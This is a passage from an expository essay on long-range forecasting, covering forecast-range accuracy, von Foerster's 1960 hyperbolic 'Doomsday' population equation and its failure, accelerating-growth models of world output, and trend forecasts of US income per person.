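| Model | Income per person: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Population: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
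|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent growth (the simple formula) | 65% | 70% | 43% | 28% | 24% | 15% |
| Unusual growth partly carries over | 70% | 72% | 58% | 70% | 67% | 55% |
| Müller and Watson, persistence left open | 71% | 65% | 45% | 71% | 69% | 76% |
| Growth rate wanders | 96% | 99% | 100% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

*Share of outcomes that fell inside the 68 percent range.*

For income per person, the simple formula gave ranges of about the right width at 10 and 25 years. For population, its ranges were far too narrow at every horizon. Population growth in one year is a good guide to growth in the next. Lunsford and West's typical estimate of the fraction of unusual growth that carries over is 0.81 for population and 0.24 for income. The factor that corrects a regression's standard error, √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), applies here too, with c now that fraction. With c = 0.81, the standard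 deviation of a long forecast is about 3.1 times what the simple formula gives. A 68 percent range at a third of its proper width should contain about a quarter of the outcomes, which is close to the 28 and 24 percent in the table.

To correct σ, forecasters can measure the correlation c between growth in one year and the next, and multiply σ by the factor. For income, c = 0.24 and the factor is 1.28, which widens the fifty-year range in the earlier example from 0.50–1.99 to 0.42–2.40.

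The two models that allow for some persistence, the second and third rows of the table, also worked reasonably well at 10 and 25 years for inflation, money growth, productivity growth and share returns. The published version, Lunsford and West (2026), keeps these conclusions. For interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of output that goes to investment, the best model was a random walk in the variable itself. The median share of outcomes that fell within its ranges was 70 percent at 10 years and 72 percent at 25, but these medians cover very different variables. For long-term interest rates, the share at 25 years was only 24 percent.

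No model gave reliable ranges at fifty years. The 76 percent for population looks acceptable, but a quarter of the samples were below 38 percent and another quarter were above 87. In four of the six models, outcomes for growth rates, inflation and share returns combined landed in the top fifth of the forecast distribution at least twice as often as they should have. Models fitted mostly to data from before 1945 probably could not have predicted the fast growth and inflation after the war. The two models with a wandering growth rate gave ranges so wide that few outcomes landed near either end.

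A wider range is more likely to contain the outcome, so coverage alone is a poor test. At 25 years, the wandering growth rate gave ranges about 14 times as wide as the simple formula's, and they contained almost every outcome. Lunsford and West therefore also used a score that penalises both width and misses. For growth rates and similar variables, the model with partial carry-over scored about as well as the simple formula. Its ranges were typically 50 percent wider at 25 years, but their better coverage made up for the extra width.

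The test provides less information than its size suggests, because each country's record contains at most four separate 25-year periods and two separate 50-year periods after the starting sample, and the countries went through the same wars and booms. Lunsford and West chose 68 percent ranges because so few periods cannot show how often rare outcomes occur. A 95 percent range for fifty years ahead, such as half to twice the forecast, therefore depends on the assumed bell curve and has not been tested comparably.

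### When the curve is wrong

The formula can give far too narrow a range when growth changes course. The forecast based on world population from 1950 to 1970 was 9.88 billion for 2020. The highest and lowest annual growth rates of the 1960s were 0.7 percentage points apart, so 0.3 points is a generous value for σ. With T = 20 and h = 50, the 95 percent range is then 8 percent either way, or about 9.1 to 10.7 billion. The actual population was 7.89 billion, nearly six standard deviations below the forecast. The range was narrow only because population had been growing so smoothly.

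Economists have found the same problem in short-range forecasting. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a paper from Australia's central bank, Michael Clements and David Hendry found that lasting shifts in the economy and badly specified models were the most persistent source of error. The 1960 curve that had world population reaching infinity in November 2026 gave a margin of only 5.5 years either way, assuming the curve itself was right. The formula also ignores the tendency of unusually fast-growing countries to slow towards the average.

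One remedy is to calculate a range for each plausible curve and publish them all. Another is to base the range on the method's past errors. Thirty-year exponential forecasts of world population made in 1970, 1980 and 1990 were 8, 13 and 17 percent too high. If the 2020 forecast of 11.4 billion for 2050 is also 8 to 17 percent too high, the population will be between 9.7 and 10.6 billion. The formula, with σ still at 0.3 points, gives 10.8 to 12.0 billion, which does not overlap with that range. The additive and logistic forecasts, 10.5 and 10.4 billion, fall only within the range from past errors.

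Three past errors are a small sample, however. Even if the next error came from the same distribution, it would have a 50% chance of falling outside the span of the first three. The errors have also grown each time, so the chance is probably higher, and a forecaster should extend the low end of the range.

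## Fits in which growth keeps speeding up: world population and world output

Exponential forecasts of world population made since 1970 have been too high, because growth has slowed. Forecasts made a century earlier would have been too low, because the growth rate was still rising. The world had about one billion people in 1800, two billion by 1925 and four billion by 1975, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), so the first doubling took 125 years and the second took 50. A forecaster in 1960 could reasonably have wanted a curve with a rising growth rate. The standard one is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate increases as the quantity grows.

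### Why the curve reaches infinity

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the series, so when a population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years. The next takes 50, the one after that 25, and so on. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + … never passes 200, so the population would double infinitely many times within 200 years.

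The algebra is short. If y is the size and c is a constant, the growth rate is c·y and the yearly increase is

dy/dt = c·y²

The reciprocal, 1/y, then changes each year by −(1/y²)·dy/dt, which is −c. It falls by the same amount every year, and a straight line that keeps falling must reach zero. If it does so at date D, then

y = 1/(c(D − t))

and y becomes infinite at D. A series of this kind is a straight line on a chart of 1/y.

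The growth rate is 1/(D − t), so the time left until D is 1 divided by the growth rate. A series growing at 2 percent a year has 50 years left, and one growing at 1 percent has 100.

The link between size and growth can also be weaker or stronger than proportional. If the growth rate is a·y^(1/k), the solution is

y = K/(D − t)^k

where K is (k/a)^k, and the time left is k divided by the growth rate. With k = 1 this is the simple case. A larger k means a weaker link, and as k grows without limit the curve turns into an ordinary exponential. Since nothing real becomes infinite, the formula must stop working at some point before D.

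### Twenty-four estimates and a date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published the best-known hyperbolic forecast, *Doomsday*, in *Science* on 4 November 1960. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, the senior author, was an Austrian-born physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

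Their argument began with the logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle quite well. Each extra fly leaves less food for the others, so growth slows. But people can communicate and form coalitions, and a population that cooperates closely enough is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better living conditions and faster growth. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore made the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, which leads to the formula with K, D and k.

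To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and checked that the estimates did not simply copy one another. Their references are mostly encyclopaedias, almanacs and yearbooks, along with a few works by demographers. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and D = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, and the whole formula was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

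The curve typically differed from an estimate by about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left produces roughly the same result as the formula. In 1960 there were 67 years left, which gives 2.7 billion people.

The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, who pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the forecast's fine print gives a margin of five and a half years either way. That is from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the data could not determine the year, let alone the day.

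As another argument for trusting the date, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that earlier rulers could have used the formula and the evidence of their own times to predict doomsday: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the margin in 1960 at about ten years. They did not print the calculations for any of these figures.

Those errors are distances from 2026.87, a date that was still in the future and came from the same formula fitted to later data, so they are not an out-of-sample test. At best they show that estimates of D settled down as data accumulated, which would also happen if growth had been hyperbolic up to 1960 and then stopped being so. A real test would have compared the population Napoleon's curve gave for 1950 with the actual population that year.

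They also ran the curve backwards, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but a population of one, "Adam," 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### How the forecast compares with later data

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages for the ten years before each date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, UN |
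|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 7% too low | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.70 | 11% too low | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 11% too low | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% too low | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 12% too high | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | 55% too high | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 3.4 times too high | 8.9% | 1.2% |

For a generation the forecast looked too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the two best-known checks, both published in *Science*. The mathematician James Serrin published the first, "Is Doomsday on Target?", in 1975, when the formula gave 3.6 billion people and the world had about four billion. Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, published the second, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", in 1987.

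Both were right about the totals, but the population's lead over the formula was already shrinking when Umpleby wrote. The abstract of *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) gives the date as 11 July 1987 and puts the four-billion mark 13 years earlier. The formula reaches four billion in 1980 and five billion in late 1989, so the lead had fallen from about six years to about two.

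Later writers disagree about when the forecast went wrong. TechSpot says it tracked the population closely until the late 1970s. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says it held until the 1990s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still above the forecast in 1994, the halfway point.

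Much of the disagreement arises because some people compare population totals and others compare growth rates. The formula's growth rate passed the real one around 1980. The forecast assumed that growth would keep speeding up, and by then it no longer was. The error didn't show in the total for another 15 years, because the formula's total had started out too low and had to catch up. Checks of long forecasts should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels. In 1987 the formula's total was only 6 or 7 percent too low, but its growth rate was about 2.5 percent a year when the true rate was about 1.8.

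By the predicted date, November 13, 2026, the world had around 8.3 billion people (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). By Shendruk's calculation, the formula implied that the population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025. *News just in* (Hart 2026) describes a call from the BBC asking Hart, a mathematician, whether the world was ending. Her explanation, like the original paper's, relies on people being able to think, unlike bacteria, which double at a steady pace.

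*Science* had already revisited the paper in October, in the economist Javier Birchenall's commentary *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. TechSpot's write-up gives the formula some credit because conventional forecasts repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and the hyperbolic curve did better. But the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s, only a few years after the paper came out.

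### Why it failed and why the margin gave no warning

Cohen explained to Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". World fertility has been falling for decades, and it may now be lower than the UN estimates. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports a new analysis finding that fertility has probably fallen below the level at which each generation replaces itself, roughly 2.1 children per woman.

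The world population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. In the decades before 1960 the rate rose mainly because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut deaths while births stayed high. Once few people die young, only a rise in births can speed growth up further, and births have a biological limit. Very high-fertility countries have about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so even a world of such countries in which nobody died would grow by only about 5 percent a year. The growth rate in the formula passes 5 percent in 2007. A reader in 1960 could have worked out from this alone that the curve would fail at least 19 years before doomsday, but not that it would fail as early as it did.

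The margin of 5.5 years covers only how far the fitted date might move if the formula were right and the 24 estimates had scattered around it a little differently. It does not account for the chance that the link between size and growth breaks.

The margin of error in the date allowed for a wide range of populations because the curve is so steep near the end. Moving the date by 5.5 years either way, with the other two constants unchanged, gives between 15 and 131 billion people for 2020. The actual population was 7.9 billion, about half the lowest value. The small typical error of 7 percent did not make the forecast reliable, for the same reason that a high R² does not.

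### Whether it was a forecast at all

According to the subtitle of the 1960 paper, population will approach infinity at the date given "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". This condition suggests that the paper was a projection and a warning. Its last page calls for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady, which by its account would require cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. Both have more or less happened. Shendruk notes that the world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

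Some readers understood this at the time. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity in 66 years, and was using the equation to draw attention to an argument about birth control. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote in a 1961 letter to *Science* that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. Von Foerster and his two co-authors replied that the equation was meant to show that births and deaths alone do not govern human numbers as they might govern those of fruit flies, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with it.

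In April 1962 the three wrote to *Science* again, under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". They applied the official demographers' distinction between projections and forecasts to their own dispute.

Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher whom von Foerster helped early in his career, discussed the paper with him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) objects that Birchenall missed the paper's tongue-in-cheek character. He says its aim was to show how hopeless it is to assume that past conditions will last, and that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits do it for them. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found the same mixture of seriousness and showmanship. An early draft had humanity "choke" to death, which von Foerster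 and his coauthors changed to the funnier "be squeezed". When *Science* sent von Foerster a reader's letter it planned to print, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke.

One serious letter in the archive came from a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia who already had two teenage daughters. She wrote to him that population growth would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. He answered that he agreed wholeheartedly.

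The defence is persuasive about the infinity but weaker on whether growth would slow without a deliberate effort. The paper makes fun of optimists who hope that "at some time, somehow, something will happen" to stop the race, and it states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". It also concludes with "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with numbers for at least three more generations. Despite the subtitle, these are forecasts by the standard of Ahlburg and Lutz, who count any statement intended to predict. What happened next was close to what the paper mocked. Some governments did push birth rates down, China's most harshly, but fertility also fell in countries with no serious population policy. The paper was therefore wrong to predict that growth would keep accelerating unless people set up some control over it.

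### From people to output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a firmer explanation for hyperbolic growth than the idea of coalitions against nature. He assumed that a larger population improves its technology faster, because it has more potential inventors and an invention, unlike a field, can serve any number of people at once. He also assumed that for most of history better technology increased the population rather than income per person. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size.

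Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years and found that larger populations had grown faster. He also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger the region, the higher its population density and level of technology. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though there are only four regions and they differed in much besides size. TechSpot reports that adding UN figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population size and growth. Those years are a tiny part of the timeline, but they contain the largest populations, so they strongly affect the result.

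Growth in world output, the value of everything the world produces, might keep speeding up after population growth has stopped doing so. Output growth did speed up for a while. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates most researchers start from, put it at 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9 percent from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1 percent from 1870 to 1913. It slipped to 1.8 percent in the years of the world wars and the Depression, rose to 4.9 percent between 1950 and 1973, and fell to about 3.2 percent over the following thirty years.

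Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read this history as a chain of exponentials in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). His simplest model adds up several exponential terms, each with its own growth rate:

Y = A·exp(pt) + B·exp(qt) + C·exp(st) + …

A fast-growing term that starts out tiny makes no visible difference for a long time, then overtakes the others within a few of its doubling times. On a logarithmic chart, the total appears as a series of straight stretches joined by bends. In Hanson's fit, output doubled about every 225,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 900 years once they farmed. In later writing he put the doubling time under industry at about 15 years. Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming.

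If another growth mode follows and the pattern holds, output would double in days or weeks. Hanson wrote that his figures "weakly" suggested that such a mode might appear within a century. His caution is justified, because the speed of the next jump is extrapolated from two earlier ones and the model contains no mechanism that would trigger it. No such jump has happened yet, but the model did not predict one by 2026. It predicts steady growth until the jump, so the last 26 years don't support the model and are at most weak evidence against it.

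David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, growth depends on the level of output, as in the hyperbolic formula, but also on continual random shocks. Each shock changes the level of output and therefore later growth. A plague delays the explosion and a run of good centuries brings it forward, so the model gives a range of possible dates for it.

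Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The growth rate rose with about the 0.55 power of output, so each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46 percent. In the fitted model, output was almost certain to explode, meaning that it would become infinite at a finite date, and the median date was 2047. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, just as von Foerster had not expected population to. When he added natural resources that production uses up, explosion led to collapse. He concluded that the human economy is unstable and might either explode or collapse.

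Roodman reported that most of the actual figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, given the earlier figures. He took this as a sign of a good fit, but if the model were right, the outcomes would be spread evenly over the percentiles and only a fifth would land in that band. The recorded history is much smoother than the model predicts, and one likely reason is that the scholars who estimated the early figures placed them along a smooth path.

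### How much is known about ancient numbers

Historians estimate the world's population in the year 1 from a few surviving censuses, mainly Roman and Chinese. For everywhere else, they use the amount of farmland, the tools people had and the density of similar societies later on. The table compares the 1960 formula with the lowest and highest figures in the US Census Bureau's compilation of published estimates.

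| Year | 1960 formula (millions) | Published estimates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 to 400 |
| 1000 | 187 | 254 to 345 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 to 540 |
| 1750 | 684 | 629 to 961 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,550 to 1,762 |

For the first three dates, the formula gives a lower population than any estimate in the compilation. With a typical error of 7 percent over 24 points, no single error can exceed 34 percent, so von Foerster and colleagues must have used much lower early figures than these. The well-known fit over two millennia therefore depended partly on the estimates in 1950s reference books.

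In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel replied to proponents of hyperbolic growth mainly by questioning their data. He argued that the figures for most of history are too close to guesswork to show whether growth sped up smoothly or stayed at a steady rate between a few jumps.

Simple arithmetic on the table supports his claim. Between the years 1 and 1000, population growth could have been anywhere from −0.05 to +0.07 percent a year, depending on which estimates one pairs. Between 1000 and 1500, it could have been 0.04 to 0.15 percent. A constant growth rate of 0.07 percent fits both ranges, and so does one that rose from 0.07 to 0.13 percent, as the 1960 formula requires. Pairing one scholar's lowest figure with another's highest exaggerates the spread, since each scholar's own series is more consistent, but that consistency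 may only reflect the scholar's assumptions. For 10,000 BCE, where Roodman's data begin, published estimates range from one million to ten million people.

Estimates of ancient output are no more reliable than those of ancient population, because they are mostly based on them. Maddison and others assumed that people long ago lived not far above subsistence, so they multiplied population by a low, nearly constant income per person. Any error in the population figure carries over into output, and the guess about income adds another.

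Defenders of the hyperbolic view can answer that the data since 1500 are much better than earlier data and show acceleration over several centuries. Garfinkel accepts the acceleration but thinks a single transition, the Industrial Revolution, explains it as well as a permanent law would. Both explanations fit the figures up to about 1970. Since then, growth in world output has held steady or slowed, which fits a single transition better than a permanent law.

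Roodman's curve has the same problem the 1960 curve had in the 1980s. Ignoring random shocks, the time to infinity is k divided by the growth rate, and his exponent of 0.55 corresponds to a k of 1.8. An explosion in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. The actual rate was about 3 percent and, apart from swings during the pandemic, has stayed near that since. As long as growth stays at 3 percent, the predicted explosion stays 60 years away. By the same rule, world population, which grew 0.87 percent in 2023, was 114 years from infinity that year, compared with 43 years in 1963.

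The remaining case for an explosion in output therefore depends on finding a new feedback between output and ideas. In the past, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, but falling fertility has broken that link. Roodman and Garfinkel were both interested in whether AI could replace it by turning extra output into extra researchers without more births. If that happened, growth could speed up again. The evidence for it would have to come from what AI systems can do, since a curve fitted to the last 12,000 years cannot show when a new feedback will start.

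## Checking the method against income per person

The best-known success of constant-growth forecasting is American income per person. Economists measure it by taking gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusting it for inflation, and dividing by the population.

### The forecast from 1929

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 with good historical data who fits a log-linear trend to US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it 58 years, to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Income per person grew by 1.81 percent a year over the fitted period and by 1.75 percent a year over the next 58 years, through the Depression, a world war and the postwar boom.

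Luck must have helped, because if yearly shocks are around 3.5 percent and permanent, the formula for a random walk with drift gives only about a one-in-ten chance of landing within 5 percent after 58 years, even when the underlying growth rate never changes. Jones's statistical tests also can't rule out a large change in growth. He found that growth in 1950–87 was only 0.1 percentage points faster than in 1880–1929, but the 95 percent range for that difference ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points. A rise of 1.88 points would have made income after 37 years about twice what it would have been with no change in growth.

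The small miss also depends on the figures Jones had in 1995, in which income per person grew 1.75 percent a year from 1929 to 1987. Dividing the current official figures in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* by those in its *Population* table gives growth of 2.32 percent a year over the same period. Against these figures, growth of 1.81 percent a year from 1929 gives an income in 1987 that is 26 percent too low.

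The likely reason is a change in method. Jones took his series from compilations made in the 1980s, when statisticians valued the output of every year at the prices of one recent year. The goods whose output rises fastest tend to become cheaper, so using later prices gives them little weight and makes growth in the early decades look slower than it was. The bureau now uses a chained index, which updates the prices every year.

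Using the newer data, *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) reports that income per person grew 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent a year from 1929 to 2007. Over fifty years, the faster rate leaves income 26 percent higher. Jones still treats steady exponential growth as the main lesson of the chart, but on its logarithmic scale a difference of that size takes up only about 6 percent of the height. In an artificial example from the blog Nintil, an exponential curve still looks like a plain exponential after noise, several bumps and a faster growth rate from 1950 are added.

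### Forecasts made in 1950, 1970 and 1990

An unsigned analysis, *The 2% per capita growth rule*, argues that the 2 percent figure comes from hindsight and that people invented the rule around 1990. It fits five trends to US income per person, all starting in 1947 and ending in 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 or 2007, and finds that each misses the 2020 level by a wide margin. The trend ending in 1980 overestimates it by about a quarter.

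Those trends all start in 1947, so the ones that end earlier are based mostly on the postwar boom. The table also includes forecasts from a longer window, which combines Jones's growth rate of 1.76 percent for 1870–1929 with the bureau's figures since then. Each forecast starts from actual income in the year it was made and runs to 2025.

| Forecast made in | Average growth since 1870 | Error in 2025 | Average growth over last 20 years | Error in 2025 |
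|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1.76% | 24% too low | – | – |
| 1950 | 1.93% | 1% too low | 3.03% | 125% too high |
| 1970 | 2.01% | 13% too high | 2.35% | 35% too high |
| 1990 | 2.04% | 18% too high | 2.19% | 24% too high |
| 2007 | 2.03% | 15% too high | 1.95% | 13% too high |

The long window does much better than the short one in 1950 and 1970. The short window did better for world population, whose growth kept slowing, but income growth has swung in both directions. The twenty years to 1950 run from the start of the Depression through the wartime recovery, so there was no good reason to expect that growth rate to last.

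The first column is also evidence against the idea that the rule dates from 1990, because the average since 1870 was close to 2 percent at every date from 1950 on. But a forecaster in 1950 did not have today's figures and would probably have given more weight to recent years than to the 1870s.

Even with the long window, the forecasts made in 1970, 1990 and 2007 are all too high. A miss of 13 to 18 percent after several decades is still good by the standards of this method, but the 2007 miss is worse than it looks because it built up in only 18 years. A straight line through the incomes of 1950 and 1970, which adds the same amount each year as the additive theory of productivity would suggest, is 25 percent too low in 2025.

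### Steady growth from temporary sources

Jones, whose 1929 exercise made the case for the steady trend, has warned since about 2000 that it may not last. Like Michael Kremer's explanation of hyperbolic growth, his argument starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. In the long run, income per person can keep growing only if the number of people looking for ideas keeps growing. That number can grow faster than the population while the share of people doing research rises, but there is a limit to that share.

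Schooling has a similar limit. Jones (2002) notes in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that fewer than 25 percent of American adults had finished high school in 1940 and more than 80 percent had by 1993. The share of workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993. Each of these increases should raise growth temporarily and leave income permanently higher.

Jones explains how a series of temporary boosts to growth can produce a straight line. Suppose a country invests a growing share of its output. Each increase speeds up growth for a while, and the share rises again before the effect fades, so growth settles at a constant rate above what the country can sustain. In the standard model, if capital has a weight of one third and the invested share starts at 15 percent of output and rises by 1 percent a year, growth runs half a percentage point above its long-run rate.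 This could continue for up to 190 years before the share reached 100 percent. Throughout that time, the logarithm of income would follow a straight line, and no test on the income series could show that this rate of growth had to end.

Jones's estimate of the temporary share of postwar growth rose from about three quarters in *Some Thoughts on the Possibility of Changes in Trend Growth* (2000) to more than 80 percent in the 2002 paper. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) splits the 2 percent annual growth in income per person into 0.7 points from the rising share of effort going into research, 0.5 from schooling, 0.3 from a better match of talent to jobs, 0.2 from a larger share of people in work, and 0.3 from population growth. Only the last of these can continue indefinitely, and population growth is itself falling. At 0.3 percent a year, income would rise by 16 percent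 in fifty years, compared with growing to 2.7 times its starting level at 2 percent.

The accounting depends on the theory, and Jones says the contribution of research is less certain than his chart suggests. The theory also does not predict when growth will slow. Schooling has nearly stopped rising among recent generations, so its half point of growth should fade first, but researchers in China and India could keep the search for ideas growing for decades. Jones names artificial intelligence as another possible boost. He also points out that electricity, engines and semiconductors never lifted growth above the trend, and may instead have kept it at 2 percent.

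Since the 2000 warning, income per person has grown by 1.3 percent a year, compared with 2.25 percent from 1950 to 2000. The warning was right about the direction, which is some support for the theory, though a slowdown could have other causes.

### Gordon's forecast

In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon (2014) predicted that output per person would grow by 0.9 percent a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007, down from 2 percent a year since 1891. Over forty years, income of about $49,000 in 2009 dollars would grow to $110,000 at 2 percent a year and to about $71,000 at 0.9 percent.

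He got there by splitting output per person into output per hour and hours worked per person, whose growth rates add up. He expected output per hour to grow by 1.3 percent a year and hours per person to fall by about 0.4 percent, as the large postwar generation retired and fewer people of working age held jobs. He thought innovation had already slowed around 1972 and did not assume it would slow further. Between 1972 and 1996, growth in output per hour dropped by a percentage point, but hours per person rose by 0.57 percent a year as women moved into paid work. These changes happened to offset each other, so income per person kept growing at 1.95 percent a year and the slowdown did not show in its trend line.

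| Period | Growth in income per person, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.00 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.78 |
| 2007–2025 | 1.26 |
| Gordon's forecast | 0.9 |
| Old trend | 2.0 |

So far the record lies between the two paths, somewhat nearer to Gordon's. Income per person in 2025 was 7 percent above the path he forecast and 12 percent below the 2 percent path. (His forecast concerns potential output, which is what the economy can produce at normal employment, but unemployment was low in both 2007 and 2025, so the comparison is fair.)

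Gordon's forecast looked excellent in 2019 but looks less accurate now. Income has already reached the level that growth of 0.9 percent a year implies for 2032. For him to be right over 25 years, income would have to stop growing until 2032. For him to be right over 40 years, growth would have to average 0.6 percent a year from here. The bureau's *Real gross domestic product per capita* shows a rise of 1.8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the latest reading. Gordon seems to have been right that growth would fall well short of 2 percent, but too pessimistic about how far short.

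Estimates of the slowdown also depend on the end year. Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown* cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who compared annual growth of 2.25 percent in the later twentieth century with 1.00 percent in the first twenty years of the twenty-first. The second period ends in 2020, a pandemic year. Ending it in 2019 gives 1.2 percent, and ending it in 2025 gives 1.3 percent.

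### Other rich countries

Economists cite the 1929 forecast for the United States because it worked there. Jones's 1995 paper also compares average growth in 1900–29 and 1950–87 for 14 other rich countries. Growth was faster after the war in all 14, typically by 1.7 percentage points a year. The gap for the United States was 0.1 points, the smallest of the fifteen, though Jones measured its early period from 1880.

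A forecaster who started from each country's income per person in 1950 and applied its growth rate from 1900 to 1929 would have done very badly by 1987. Actual income was almost twice the forecast in the typical country, 26 percent higher in Canada, and more than four times as high in Japan.

Jones thinks investment earned unusually high returns in the countries the war damaged most because they were rebuilding, and that growth slowed as they finished. Growth did slow after 1950 in Japan, Germany, Austria, Italy and France. But this explanation came afterwards, and nobody in 1929 could have used it to identify the country where the trend would hold.

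The fifteen countries are a selected group, since they are all rich now. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, point out that calling a country a leader is circular, because leaders are the ones that kept growing. In 1890 Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany and much richer than Sweden or Italy, so a forecaster could reasonably have chosen it as a promising economy to extrapolate.

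Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers report one strikingly accurate forecast. Denmark's income per person grew by 1.90 percent a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate for 94 years gives $23,212 for 2010, in 1990 dollars, which is just over 1 percent below the actual figure of $23,513. Their text dates the starting income to 1910, but the calculation counts from 1916. Counting from 1910 would make the forecast 11 percent too high. They present the example as a warning, since they think the method worked only because Denmark was growing at close to the average rate for all countries.

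### How growth carries over from one decade to the next

Jones credits Summers, by way of another economist, with the idea of presenting American growth as a forecast from 1929. Two decades later, though, Summers and Pritchett wrote what is probably the strongest case against extending a country's growth rate into the future.

The check measured how well growth in income per person in one decade predicted growth in a later decade, using data from 1950 to 2010 for up to 142 countries.

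| Decades compared | Correlation between growth rates |
|---|---|
| Next to each other | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade in between | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades in between | −0.02 to 0.15 |

Growth in one decade accounts for at most 13 percent of the variation in growth between countries in the next. A regression of growth on its value in the decade before gave a coefficient of around 0.3. Extending a trend amounts to assuming a coefficient of 1, and ignoring past growth amounts to assuming 0. A coefficient of 0.3 implies regression to the mean. If the average country grows by 2 percent a year, the forecast for a country growing by 6 percent would be about 3.2 percent a year in the next decade.

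Correlations between growth rates in neighbouring twenty-year periods were only slightly higher, at 0.26 to 0.46. Some of the weakness must come from large errors in the national accounts of many developing countries, which lower the measured correlation even where true growth is steady. But measurement errors cannot explain cases like Brazil, which grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then stagnated.

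Pritchett and Summers also found that booms last longer than slumps. The coefficient relating growth in one decade to growth in the next was 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for slower ones. This means that fast growers lost more than half of their lead over the average in the following decade, and slow growers made up almost all of their shortfall. This difference had disappeared by the most recent years in their data, so it may not be permanent.

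Professional forecasters make the same mistake in a milder form. In the International Monetary Fund's 2013 forecasts for 185 countries, an extra percentage point of past growth went with an extra 0.48 points of forecast growth. In historical data over similar periods, it went with an extra 0.26 points of actual later growth.

### China and India

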